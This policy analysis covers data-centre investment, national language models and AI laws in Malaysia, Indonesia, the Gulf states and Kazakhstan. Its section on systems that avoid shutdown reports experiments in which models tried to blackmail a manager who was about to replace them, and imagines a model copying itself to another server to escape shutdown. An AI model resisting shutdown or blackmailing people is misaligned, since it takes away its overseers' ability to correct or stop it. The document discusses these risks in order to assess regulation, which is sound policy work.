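Indonesia has almost eight times Malaysia's population but a much smaller data-centre industry. Most of its sites are around Jakarta. Batam, an island about 20 kilometres from Singapore, is trying to attract the same overflow as Johor. Like Malaysia, Indonesia hosts both American and Chinese firms, with cloud regions run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent.

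Indonesia has a deal similar to ByteDance's in Malaysia. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. According to The Decoder, ByteDance has discussed using more than 7,000 Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, about a fifth as many as it plans to use in Malaysia.

Chinese tenants have little reason to move from Johor to Indonesia now. BIS put both countries on the licence list on the same day, and the limit on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide. The INF Tech deal alone is more than seven times that limit. The Megaspeed affair also involves Indonesia. The United States listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry replied that it had no record of the company in Malaysia, and Tan identifies the company as an Indonesian subsidiary.

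To escape the rule, a tenant would need chips that the rule does not cover. Garcia Herrero sees no quick replacement in China, where she estimates that leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55 to 75 per cent below Nvidia's H100. She also notes that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under the rule.

### Autonomy or exposure?

*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes professed neutrality as part of the region's appeal, because it let American computing technology meet Chinese demand. A host with two sets of customers should also be harder to pressure, since it can replace one with the other. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor across all industries combined, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore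 with about 38 billion each. Malaysia was also free of the conditions that the UAE had to accept, at least until November 2026.

Malaysia matters to China too. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad. Garcia Herrero adds that two-thirds of the rented share, or about 15 per cent of China's total, comes from South-east Asia. In principle, Malaysia could ask China for something in return for providing so much computing power.

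The American and Chinese customers both depend on chips from the United States, which leaves Malaysia little room to act on its own. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would deploy AI servers with Huawei chips on a national scale. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day or so, after the White House's AI adviser drew attention to them. In November 2026 the United States changed the terms for every Chinese tenant in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government had to ask what the new terms meant.

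Besides losing some Chinese tenants because of their nationality, Malaysia could lose some American ones because Washington wants them at home. In November Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres overseas. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that this could affect about 10 per cent of the country's planned capacity, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). The details are not settled, and Kenanga thinks a complete withdrawal is unlikely.

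The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027. Garcia Herrero expects the future of the chip rule to depend on negotiations between the two countries, in which China can use its control of rare earths as leverage. The two governments could loosen or tighten the rule without consulting Malaysia or the other countries where the chips are.

On this evidence, serving both sides brought Malaysia a lot of investment but little autonomy. It could take Chinese tenants only as long as the United States let it. If American companies now fill the space that Chinese ones leave, Johor will resemble the Abu Dhabi campus, with American users and American conditions. Malaysia has accepted the November conditions without getting anything comparable to the place on the list of approved entities that the UAE negotiated.

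## How national language models are built and how good they are

A state with few chips can still have a national language model, because adapting an existing model costs far less than building a large data centre. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026). The number of projects that further train an open-weight model on local text had more than doubled since the end of 2024.

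### Three routes to a national model

The most expensive route is to train a model from scratch. The developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them as the model predicts the next piece of text, trillions of times. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi did this for K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, released in September 2026. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that four of the six share a training text of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

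Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. The largest K2 Horizon model uses about 23 billion of its parameters on any one token, so it takes less compute to train. By this rule, the main training of all six models took about 8 × 10^24 operations, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. About 2,700 H100 chips could do that in three months if they ran 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus should hold about 90 times as much compute.

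A cheaper method is continual pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished open-weight model further on local text. The new model keeps most of the original's reasoning and coding ability. MBZUAI and its partners Cerebras and Inception42 made the Arabic family Jais 3 this way in 2026, training the K2 Horizon models on another 201.5 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the amount in their original training. The main risk is that the model loses earlier abilities, so a quarter of the added tokens repeated K2 Horizon's training data.

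The cheapest way to build a national model is to fine-tune a foreign one on example questions and answers, or to give it written instructions about language and tone without changing its parameters. Both methods can change how a model answers but add much less to what it knows. The UAE's plan to offer ChatGPT nationwide doesn't require an Emirati model.

### Why Arabic can cost more than English

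A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, the units a language model processes. Developers usually build the tokeniser from sample text, starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If the sample text is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Arabic words stay split into several tokens.

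When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that its previous tokeniser used 27 tokens for a two-sentence greeting in English and 53 for the same greeting in Arabic. The developers' report *Jais 3* (2026) gives an average of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word for that tokeniser and 1.86 for the one that Jais 3 shares with K2 Horizon. Commercial services charge by the token, so Arabic speakers paid more for the same request, and they could fit less text into a model's context window. A window of 512,000 tokens, which most Jais 3 models have, holds about 275,000 Arabic words at 1.86 tokens per word and 123,000 at 4.17.

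Developers can fix this by adding Arabic entries to an existing vocabulary, as the makers of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM did, or by building a new tokeniser. Jais 2's developers built one with 150,272 entries from a sample that was 31 per cent Arabic and 21 per cent English, according to *Jais 2* (2026). Malay and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet and are usually less affected. American companies have also improved their tokenisers. OpenAI's newer one cut the Arabic greeting to 26 tokens, only two more than the English, so token costs are now a weak reason to build a national model.

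### The shortage of text

A shortage of good text is harder to fix. Jais 2 had 624 billion Arabic tokens to train on, less than 3 per cent of the number K2 Horizon used across all languages. Arabic speakers write formally in Modern Standard Arabic but speak regional dialects, which they increasingly type in Latin letters (Arabizi). Much of the Arabic on the web is news, religious or classical prose.

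Only about 19 per cent of Jais 3's main training mix was natural Arabic from the web and literature. Twice as much was Arabic that software had translated or generated. Some of the software was Chinese. Zhipu's GLM-5 translated English conversations into Arabic dialects, and Alibaba's Qwen rewrote web passages in formal, humorous and simplified styles.

AI-generated text carries traces of the model that wrote it. The developers removed 789,812 of 13.7 million recycled conversations because an answer named another AI model. In 27,120 of the removed conversations, the assistant identified itself as that model, usually ChatGPT.

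The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi body behind Falcon, used only native Arabic text for an earlier model. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, by Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, illustrates the benefit with the saying "your hand is in cold water", which describes someone with an easy life. Llama 3.1 explained it as needing help, perhaps with money, while the paper's model explained it correctly. One proverb is weak evidence, but translated English conversations are unlikely to teach a model such sayings.

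Automatic filters can make the shortage worse. Developers use them to remove junk from web text, and rules that suit English can discard good Arabic. The Jais 3 developers read samples of the text their filters had rejected and found that one rule had removed 56 per cent of a collection of hadith (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds) because the text included vowel marks missing from the filter's word list. Another rule flagged parts of ordinary words, including the word for "customer", as obscenities.

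Training on more Arabic text does not always produce a better model, because a model also learns facts and reasoning from English. The Jais 2 developers ran 56 small trials and, after further tests, settled on 28 per cent Arabic, 40 per cent general web text, 20 per cent mathematics, 10 per cent code and 2 per cent synthetic text. When they raised Arabic to 80 per cent for the last tenth of a small model's training, its average score on Arabic tests rose only from 42.5 to 43.0, while its English average fell from 47.5 to 47.0.

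### The main models and what they are based on

A dash means the table lacks the information. "None" means the developer trained the model, or the base model it started from, without using anyone else's model.

| State | Model | Parameters | Foreign base model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Jais 3 (November 2026) | 0.9 to 375 billion | None | Open weights |
| UAE | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | 0.9 to 375 billion | None | Open weights |
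| UAE | Falcon-H1-Arabic (January 2026) | 3, 7 and 34 billion | None | Open weights |
| Saudi Arabia | humain-m3 (September 2026) | 428 billion | MiniMax M3 (China) | Preview, open weights planned |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 34B (2025) | 34 billion | — | Humain Chat |
| Qatar | Fanar-27B (March 2026) | 27 billion | Gemma 3 (United States) | — |
| Malaysia | ILMU (2025) | — | — | YTL's own services |
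| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI (2024) | 8 and 9 billion | Llama 3 and Gemma 2 (United States) | Open weights |
| Kazakhstan | AlemLLM (2025) | 247 billion | — | — |
| Kazakhstan, UAE | Sherkala (2025) | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 (United States) | Open weights |

The UAE has the most complete set of models. The K2 line is the most open, because MBZUAI aims to publish the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models, as it did for the previous generation, *K2-V2* (2025). Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *K2 Horizon* that the promised data was still missing when K2 Horizon came out, but the November report lists it among the released material. Jais is aimed at ordinary Arabic speakers, and Jais 2 runs as a chat app on the web and on phones.

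Alsuwaidi (2026) introduced Falcon-Emirati, the newest Falcon model, in October. It has 7 billion parameters and is designed for the Emirati dialect, its idioms and their cultural context, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad. The larger Falcon-H1-Arabic models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and other languages.

Saudi Arabia has moved from an American base model to a Chinese one. Most of its early ALLaM models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Meta's Llama 2, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026). SDAIA, the government data agency, also trained one 7-billion-parameter version from scratch.

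In September 2026 Humain presented humain-m3, which was built by training MiniMax M3, an open-weight model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, on more than a trillion additional tokens of native Arabic content. HUMAIN (2026) announced that it had commissioned humain-m3 and that MiniMax had developed it, though Wallstreetcn treats the model as a Saudi achievement that took three months. The first Jais model came out in 2023, so Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) is wrong to call humain-m3 the first large model designed specifically for Arabic.

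Private firms lead model development in Malaysia and Indonesia. Indosat and GoTo built their first Sahabat-AI models by adapting American models to Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. They started from versions that Singapore's national AI programme had already trained on South-east Asian languages. In Türkiye, the software firm VNGRS trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model called Kumru from scratch, while the online retailer Trendyol has adapted Alibaba's Qwen.

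### How good they are

Humain has the best result for a national model against American ones. Its humain-m3 averaged 89.4 per cent on seven public Arabic tests and came first on five of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 87.3. The base model, MiniMax M3, averaged 80.3 before it was trained on more Arabic text, so the extra training helped.

A two-point lead is small, though, and the company that commissioned the model published the scores. Arabic tests also contain many errors. One widely used question gives the number of NATO members as 15, when there are 32. The Jais 3 developers had three AI judges check 15 sets of test questions and removed the 5.3 per cent that all three flagged as flawed. If Humain's tests have a similar error rate, the share of flawed questions is larger than the model's lead. Both American companies have since released stronger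 models.

The Jais 3 developers say their largest model is competitive in Arabic with Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range Anthropic model. They report that Jais 3 scores 9 to 35 points higher on Arabic tests than the K2 Horizon models it was built from. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 30 points above its predecessor.

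Outsiders can adapt a foreign model just as well. The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard combines seven tests of knowledge, language and trustworthiness. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling* reports the average scores of four models on these tests.

| Model | Origin of the base model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 | China | 80.2 |
| D2IL-Arabic-Qwen2.5-72B | China | 75.9 |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic 34B | UAE | 74.9 |
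| Llama 3.3 70B, without Arabic adaptation | United States | 74.5 |

*State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) introduced the winning model, which also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on average and on four of the seven tests. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presents its model's lead over the much larger Llama 3.3 as evidence of good design. The result is fair evidence of efficiency, but the lead is 0.4 points, and the institute says scores can differ by up to about a point depending on the software that runs the test.

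Most Arabic leaderboards also use a format that suits older models. They check which multiple-choice option a model assigns the highest probability, without letting it reason first. Jais 3's developers instead had every model write out a full answer, which an AI judge compared with the answer key.

Local training does not guarantee cultural knowledge. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) tested small Arabic-centred models, including versions of Jais, ALLaM and Fanar. They scored from about 0.33 to 0.81 out of 1, while some models outside this group scored above 0.9. Larger models do not always do better either. The 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Falcon-H1-Arabic both scored around 80 per cent on a test of Arab culture, and the smaller one did slightly better on dialects.

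In a test published in 2025, Abdessalam Bouchekif and colleagues gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on Islamic inheritance law, which assigns relatives fixed fractions of an estate. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 answered more than 90 per cent correctly, while ALLaM and Fanar got less than half right. The questions require several steps of reasoning as well as religious knowledge, and the Arabic models were much weaker at reasoning. Jais 3 would probably do better, because it has a stronger base model and its developers included inheritance law in its fine-tuning.

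The usual test for Malay is MalayMMLU, which has about 24,000 questions from Malaysian school subjects. When YTL launched ILMU in August 2025, it said the model outperformed leading foreign models in Malay, but that comparison predates the frontier models of 2026.

### Teaching a model local norms

Developers can shape a model's values from the first stage of training by choosing which texts it learns from. Jais 2's developers had experts review and correct religious material entry by entry. They also spelled out religious expressions that Arabic writers often abbreviate to a single symbol, such as the blessing that follows the Prophet's name, so that the model would learn the words.

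Fine-tuning is more direct. The developers fine-tuned Jais 2 on over 20 million pairs of instructions and good answers, including answers to questions about Islam and interpretations of dreams. Dream interpretation has a long tradition in Islamic scholarship, but a model trained mainly on English might treat a question about it as psychology or superstition. The developers made dream interpretation a separate task with its own training data and test. In a later stage, called preference alignment, developers give the model a better and a worse answer to the same question and train it to favour the better one. The people who rank the answers therefore decide what the model treats as polite, pious or offensive.

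Jais 3's fine-tuning data includes Islamic questions, poetry and facts about the UAE, along with a safety set. When cleaning the data, the developers deliberately kept both refusals and educational answers to sensitive questions. A model needs both to learn the difference between explaining a taboo subject and helping someone do harm. MBZUAI also tests whether K2 Horizon stays neutral on controversial regional questions. Neutrality is a political choice, because a government may regard one side of a dispute as settled law.

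Local people do less of the work on national language models than the name suggests. For Jais 3, AI judges scored the dialect translations on accuracy, meaning and naturalness. The developers report human ratings for only 50 short samples of the translated reasoning data, with an average of 4.95 out of 5. The score is reassuring for short passages, but an earlier pilot found that translations of long mathematical arguments often broke off early.

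### Published safety tests

Safety reporting varies widely between model families. In announcing Falcon-H1-Arabic, the Technology Innovation Institute warned of bias and invented facts and advised users to add their own safeguards, but gave no safety scores. The Jais 2 report has a chapter on safety in data preparation, fine-tuning and prompting, and includes an Arabic safety test. For K2 Horizon, MBZUAI has published results on how well the models refuse harmful requests specific to the region, compared with K2-V2 and Chinese models.

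The best public test of ALLaM is small. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) tested the model through Humain Chat with 23 prompts, each run five times. They covered standard Arabic, five dialects, reasoning and attempts to provoke unsafe answers. Three American models graded the 115 responses. Nacar concluded that ALLaM was ready for practical use, but with so few prompts, only a handful can have concerned safety.

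It is also unclear whether foreign models can judge Arabic answers well. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* had models attack one another and grade the results. ALLaM's grades agreed very little with those of general-purpose models, scoring 0.03 to 0.15, while some general-purpose models reached 0.72 with each other. The paper suggests that Arabic may need specialised judges, but ALLaM could equally be a poor judge. To find out, Arabic-speaking people would have to grade the same answers.

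Adapting a model can also weaken its existing safeguards. *Jais 3* cites research showing that even harmless fine-tuning can do this, so a safety test of MiniMax M3 or Gemma 3 does not cover the Saudi or Qatari model built from it. The problem is greater for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it not to refuse. Tests of refusals and neutrality do not measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without its safeguards. This matters more as the models improve, and Jais 3 can already operate a computer terminal and carry out multi-step tasks.

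### How independent a national model is

Owning a copy of a model protects against a foreign supplier withdrawing its service. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic suspended access to its new model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, because of a US export-control order, and did not restore it worldwide until July. A ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have had to stop or switch to another model, but the suspension would not have affected a ministry running Jais 3 on its own machines.

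Qatar's report *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes digital sovereignty as a design principle and stresses that a Qatari institute built and runs every component without outside providers. Yet Fanar-27B is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 3. Qatar can keep using the version it has, subject to Google's licence, but if Google stopped releasing such models, Qatar would have to find another base or train its own. Humain depends on MiniMax for both the base model and the Arabic training. It could hire people who know how to do that training, but its staff will not learn how from the finished model.

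A base model may also carry over biases from the country where it was developed. Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on political content, and further training in Arabic does not necessarily remove what a model learned about Taiwan or Xinjiang. Saudi Arabia's choice of MiniMax may also add to American worries about its ties with China. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes those ties as deepening while the kingdom pursues American technology partnerships.

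The UAE has the best claim to independence because it can make its own base models, but its developers also rely on other countries. The Institute of Foundation Models operates in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. Jais 2 was trained almost entirely on two supercomputers in California that the American company Cerebras built with G42.

Chips are less of an obstacle to building national models than to building frontier models. G42's 35,000 approved Blackwell chips have more than 30 times the computing power of the 2,700 H100s that could train the whole K2 Horizon family in three months. If American exports stopped tomorrow, the UAE could keep producing similar models for years on the chips it already has, though these models would fall further behind American and Chinese ones.

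## National AI laws and what they require of developers

Developers of national models largely decide for themselves which safety tests to run and publish. A government can set these requirements by law, but few of these states have tried. Kazakhstan has a general AI law in force and Malaysia is drafting one. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia rely mostly on ethical principles, strategies and older laws on data and cybercrime.

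### Malaysia's proposed bill

Malaysia's AI guidelines of September 2024 are voluntary. According to AI Malaysia's *AI Governance & Policy*, a government page, the country has no dedicated AI law, but five statutes on personal data, cyber security, copyright, communications and online safety may apply. On 10 July 2026 the National AI Office published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill and gave the public three weeks to comment.

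Malaysia's AI bill would cover systems sold, used, designed or developed in the country, as well as systems hosted abroad if the organisation using them is established in Malaysia. Baker McKenzie explains that a "developer" is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, including the party that trains the model and anyone who later modifies it. A "deployer" is anyone who puts the system into real-world use. A Malaysian bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model to assess loans, and then uses it, would be both. The foreign company that trained the original model would probably be a developer too. According to The Star's *Evolving AI could outpace regulation, warn experts* (2026), the lawyer Thulasy Suppiah wants the bill to make this explicit so that the local user does not bear all the responsibility for design decisions made elsewhere.

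Developers and deployers would need to have "due regard" for five principles, which the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) lists as human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and data governance. Due regard means applying the principles actively, in proportion to a system's context and likely impact. Under the human dignity principle, important decisions would remain open to human review. Under the safety and security principle, developers would address risks before they materialise and take more care where harm is more foreseeable or severe.

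A requirement to show due regard may be weaker than what Malaysia's government first promised. In January 2026 the deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, told parliament that the bill would create a statutory duty of care, according to The Sun's *Malaysia’s AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026). A duty of care usually makes a company liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions, whereas a company can often show due regard by documenting that it considered a principle. The final text could still contain both. Malay Mail reported that Wilson also said existing laws would deal with any harm AI causes, which leaves the bill to concentrate on prevention.

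#### Harms and risk tiers

The consultation paper treats risk as the possibility of any of four harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty protected by the constitution, and breach of any written law. Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab, who researches cyber security at Universiti Malaya, objected in The Star that this list leaves out biased hiring software and the spread of misinformation. The harm of breaching a written law covers such cases only where another statute already forbids them. But Rahmat Lim & Partners describe the list as a non-exhaustive baseline, so the government could add to it.

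The bill would ban only the top risk tier, systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. A system that creates a risk of harm without that intent would be high-risk, and its developer would have to assess and document the risks, monitor the system and provide for human oversight. Systems with no foreseeable harm would be low-risk and subject only to the general principles and lighter requirements.

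Malaysia's proposed law would base its ban on intent, which is an odd choice. A laboratory that trains a model able to help design a biological weapon will usually have intended only to make it good at biology. The model would therefore be classed as high-risk, however lethal its advice, and the laboratory could carry on once it had met the requirements, while a small-time fraudster's voice-cloning tool would be banned. The regulator could address this by setting strict conditions for the most capable models, since the proposal lets it tailor obligations to a class of system. So far, though, the examples of high-risk activity are all particular uses. *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), by the consultancy Access Partnership, lists clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure.

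#### Incident reports and the new regulator

Incident reporting may be the most useful part of the bill for AI safety. An incident would be any failure, weakness, misuse or unexpected effect that causes harm or could cause it, so near misses count. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A company's report would describe what happened, the harm it could lead to, the root cause if known, and how the company contained and fixed the problem. Members of the public could also file complaints. As it stands, the definition would cover many ordinary chatbot errors, and without a severity threshold, the serious reports could be hard to find among the trivial ones.

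A new Central AI Authority would receive the reports. Its safety function would include maintaining the risk framework, supervising assessments, supporting tests and cooperating with other countries on technical matters. It would also investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risk, and it could delegate powers to sector regulators. Neither law firm's summary mentions fines or an explicit power to stop a training run. The authority's third job would be to help companies and public bodies adopt AI, partly through "sandboxes" where they can test systems under lighter rules.

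The bill would exempt personal use and systems used "solely" for national defence or security. Ainuddin accepts that such exemptions are common but fears that a loose definition of national security could shield surveillance tools and facial recognition. Thulasy would allow security systems to be kept secret but still require their operators to govern them responsibly. The word "solely" usefully limits the exemption, because the law would still cover a general-purpose model that the army rents alongside banks and hospitals. But a model trained only for the armed forces would be exempt, even though military models may be among the more dangerous ones.

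### The timetable and the safety institute

Malaysia's AI governance bill is behind schedule. In February 2026 the digital ministry expected to put it before parliament within the year (Free Malaysia Today, *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year*, 2026). By September the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, allowed for a delay until the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected by early 2027, says Gobind*, 2026). In October he expected the bill in early 2027 and promised stricter controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026). Parliament must then pass the bill and the government must staff a new regulator, so developers are unlikely to face enforceable duties for some time after that.

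Malaysia is also setting up an AI safety institute. On 28 July 2026 the prime minister launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent state company that takes over the work of the National AI Office and lists the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe) as one of its six functions. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* treats the institute as part of that launch, but on 24 November Gobind told parliament that the government was still developing it. He expects it to research, test and assess AI risks and to develop evaluation methods and standards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

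The institute has an advisory role with regulators, and its parent company is responsible for spreading AI through the economy. Its staff may therefore have to report serious flaws in systems that their own colleagues are promoting. They will also need access to the models, but a foreign developer can refuse to let them test an unreleased one unless the bill gives the Central AI Authority the right to demand access.

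### Systems that avoid being shut down

On 28 October 2026 Gobind told parliament that the government recognised the risks of autonomous AI, including the risk that systems may act against human instructions and avoid being switched off. He attributed the warning to Anthropic, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. Anthropic has published experiments in which models in a simulated company tried to blackmail a manager who was about to replace them. Gobind presented the AI Governance Bill as part of Malaysia's response, along with the safety institute and a code of ethics.

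The July proposals have no separate category for such a system, though some of their general provisions could cover one. Resisting shutdown is not itself one of the four listed harms, but a system that does so would be high-risk if this could foreseeably lead to one of them. This is easy to argue for an AI agent that helps to run a power grid and much harder for a model that only misleads its testers. It is also unclear whether a machine can commit a "breach of any written law", since laws bind people and organisations. Gobind similarly told parliament in June that AI has no legal personality and that responsibility must rest with the humans and organisations behind it, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026).

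The duty to report incidents fits better. Suppose a developer in Johor tells a model during a test that it will be shut down, and the model copies itself to another server. The developer would probably have to report this as an unexpected effect that could cause harm, even if engineers deleted the copy within minutes. But the proposals do not specifically require developers to run such tests, so the bill would do more to collect evidence of this behaviour than to make developers look for it.

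The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to test it for such risks. The cluster that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia could do about 55 times that many eight-bit operations in three months. A similar threshold in the Malaysian bill would let the regulator identify the most capable models before anything went wrong.

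### Kazakhstan's law

Kazakhstan's AI law was adopted on 17 November 2025 and took effect on 18 January 2026. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places most duties on the "owners and holders" of AI systems. They must manage risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, throughout a system's life and review those risks at least once a year. They must also keep documentation, protect the system from unauthorised access and support its users.

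The law bans seven functions, including manipulating people into harmful decisions, exploiting vulnerable people, scoring people on their social behaviour and inferring race or religion from biometric data in order to discriminate. An owner who finds a risk of any of these must act immediately, switching the system off if necessary. The ban covers both creating and operating such systems and, unlike Malaysia's top tier, does not generally depend on the developer's intent. The seven functions do not include helping to build weapons or escaping human control.

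The law's risk classes are less suitable for frontier models. An owner classifies a system as minimal, medium or high risk according to what would happen if it failed or stopped. This suits software that controls trains or pays pensions, but a model in training could count as minimal risk whatever it had learned to do, because a laboratory could switch it off without anyone else noticing. The classification also doesn't cover the danger that a system resists shutdown and keeps running.

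The law also classifies systems by autonomy, which comes closer to Gobind's concern. A "high autonomy" system is one designed to make decisions that people cannot correct or cancel. The law leaves the rules for such systems to other legislation. It is doubtful whether the definition covers a model that its makers designed to be correctable but that turned out not to be.

*Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) points out that the country's AI law does not define a developer. This makes it hard to divide responsibility between a foreign laboratory such as OpenAI, the local firm that builds its model into a product, and the Kazakh owner of that product. Developers can still be liable under the general rule that everyone involved in creating a system answers for their part in it. But someone who suffered harm would normally have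 to prove fault, which the two lawyers consider virtually impossible with a complex machine-learning system. They add that the fines are not significant for medium and large companies. High-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure need an outside audit.

### Principles and decrees in the other three states

The UAE has a national AI strategy that runs to 2031 and a 2024 charter with 12 principles, including safety and human oversight, but neither binds private developers. The binding rules apply to particular sectors or zones. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, a 2023 regulation requires companies to tell people when an autonomous system processes their personal data. The federal data-protection law of 2021 applies more widely but exempts government bodies.

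Since January 2024, Abu Dhabi has had a council for AI and advanced technology that sets the emirate's policy on research, infrastructure and investment. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, also chairs G42. This arrangement lets the emirate make decisions quickly, but any rule the council wrote for large AI developers would apply first to G42.

SDAIA, Saudi Arabia's state data agency, has issued AI ethics principles that resemble a law in some respects. They set out four levels of risk, the highest of which is "unacceptable". But there are no penalties for ignoring them, and SDAIA encourages compliance mainly by awarding badges to organisations that follow them. The kingdom's data-protection law, by contrast, is binding and carries fines.

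The more original Saudi proposal is the draft Global AI Hub Law, which the communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025. It would allow "data embassies", which are data centres on Saudi soil where a foreign country's law applies to the data. Estonia has kept backups of its state records in Luxembourg on similar terms since the late 2010s. The Saudi draft goes further by allowing three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government could run a hub for its own use under an agreement with the kingdom. In the second, an approved operator could run the hub and serve customers under the foreign country's law. In the third, a Saudi provider could host customers' data under the law of a foreign state designated by the kingdom.

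Data embassies could help Saudi Arabia attract customers who distrust its courts or fear its security services. They would also make it harder for the kingdom to regulate dangerous AI on its own territory. If a laboratory trained a model in a hub under American law, a Saudi official who wanted to see the model's safety tests might have to ask an American court or agency for help. Saudi Arabia could avoid this by writing safety conditions into its agreement with each country, but it would have to do so before the data centre opened.

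In 2025 Indonesia's communications ministry drafted two presidential regulations, one setting out a national AI roadmap and the other on AI ethics. Both were still waiting for the president's signature at the start of 2026. A presidential regulation is binding, and the government can issue one without a vote in parliament. But under Indonesian law only statutes and regional regulations can create criminal penalties, so these regulations would have to rely on administrative measures or existing laws. The ministry's 2023 ethics circular is voluntary.

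### Five questions

The table compares the main AI rules in each state. The Malaysian row describes the July 2026 proposals, and the Indonesian row describes the 2023 circular.

| State | Is it binding? | Does it reach the training of frontier models? | Must developers report incidents? | Does it apply to data-centre operators? | Are state uses exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Not until parliament passes it | Yes, whoever trains a model is a developer | Yes, including near misses | Only if they shape or run the AI system | Yes, if solely for defence or security |
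| Kazakhstan | Yes | Partly, through the duties of owners and holders | Not among owners' main duties | Only if they own or hold the AI system | Some bans allow exceptions by law |
| UAE | No, apart from sector and data rules | No | No general duty | No | The federal data law exempts government |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Only as voluntary principles | No | No, though the draft hub law would | No, the principles include public bodies |
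| Indonesia | No | Only as voluntary principles | No | No | No, the circular includes public bodies |

Most of these states require companies to report leaks of personal data. These rules would not require a company to report a model that deceived its testers or wrote working malware in a trial, because no personal data would have leaked.

The column on data centres matters most for states whose main role in AI is hosting. Access Partnership suggests that the Malaysian bill could reach data centres and even semiconductor companies. Under the paper's definitions, that depends on what the operator does. A landlord that supplies a building, power and cooling does not shape what a model can do or decide how anyone uses it. A cloud company that runs the model for customers and can suspend it looks more like a deployer. Many of Johor's big operators are closer to landlords, but they would be the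 easiest companies for a regulator to reach because they have staff and property in Malaysia.

### A dangerous model in Johor, then in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a foreign laboratory with no office in Malaysia rents space and chips in Johor, and its staff train a model there remotely. Late in training, its engineers find that the model can break into the control systems of power stations with little human help.

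In December 2026 Malaysian law does not require the laboratory to tell anyone about the training run, test the model or report what the engineers found. The chip permits apply to hardware that leaves the country. The Cyber Security Act requires designated operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on their own systems, which does not cover a model that could be used in an attack but has not been. The police could investigate if someone used it against a Malaysian power station. Until then the United States might have more rules to enforce than Malaysia, for instance if the laboratory had a Chinese parent company and rented more computing power than BIS allows without a licence.

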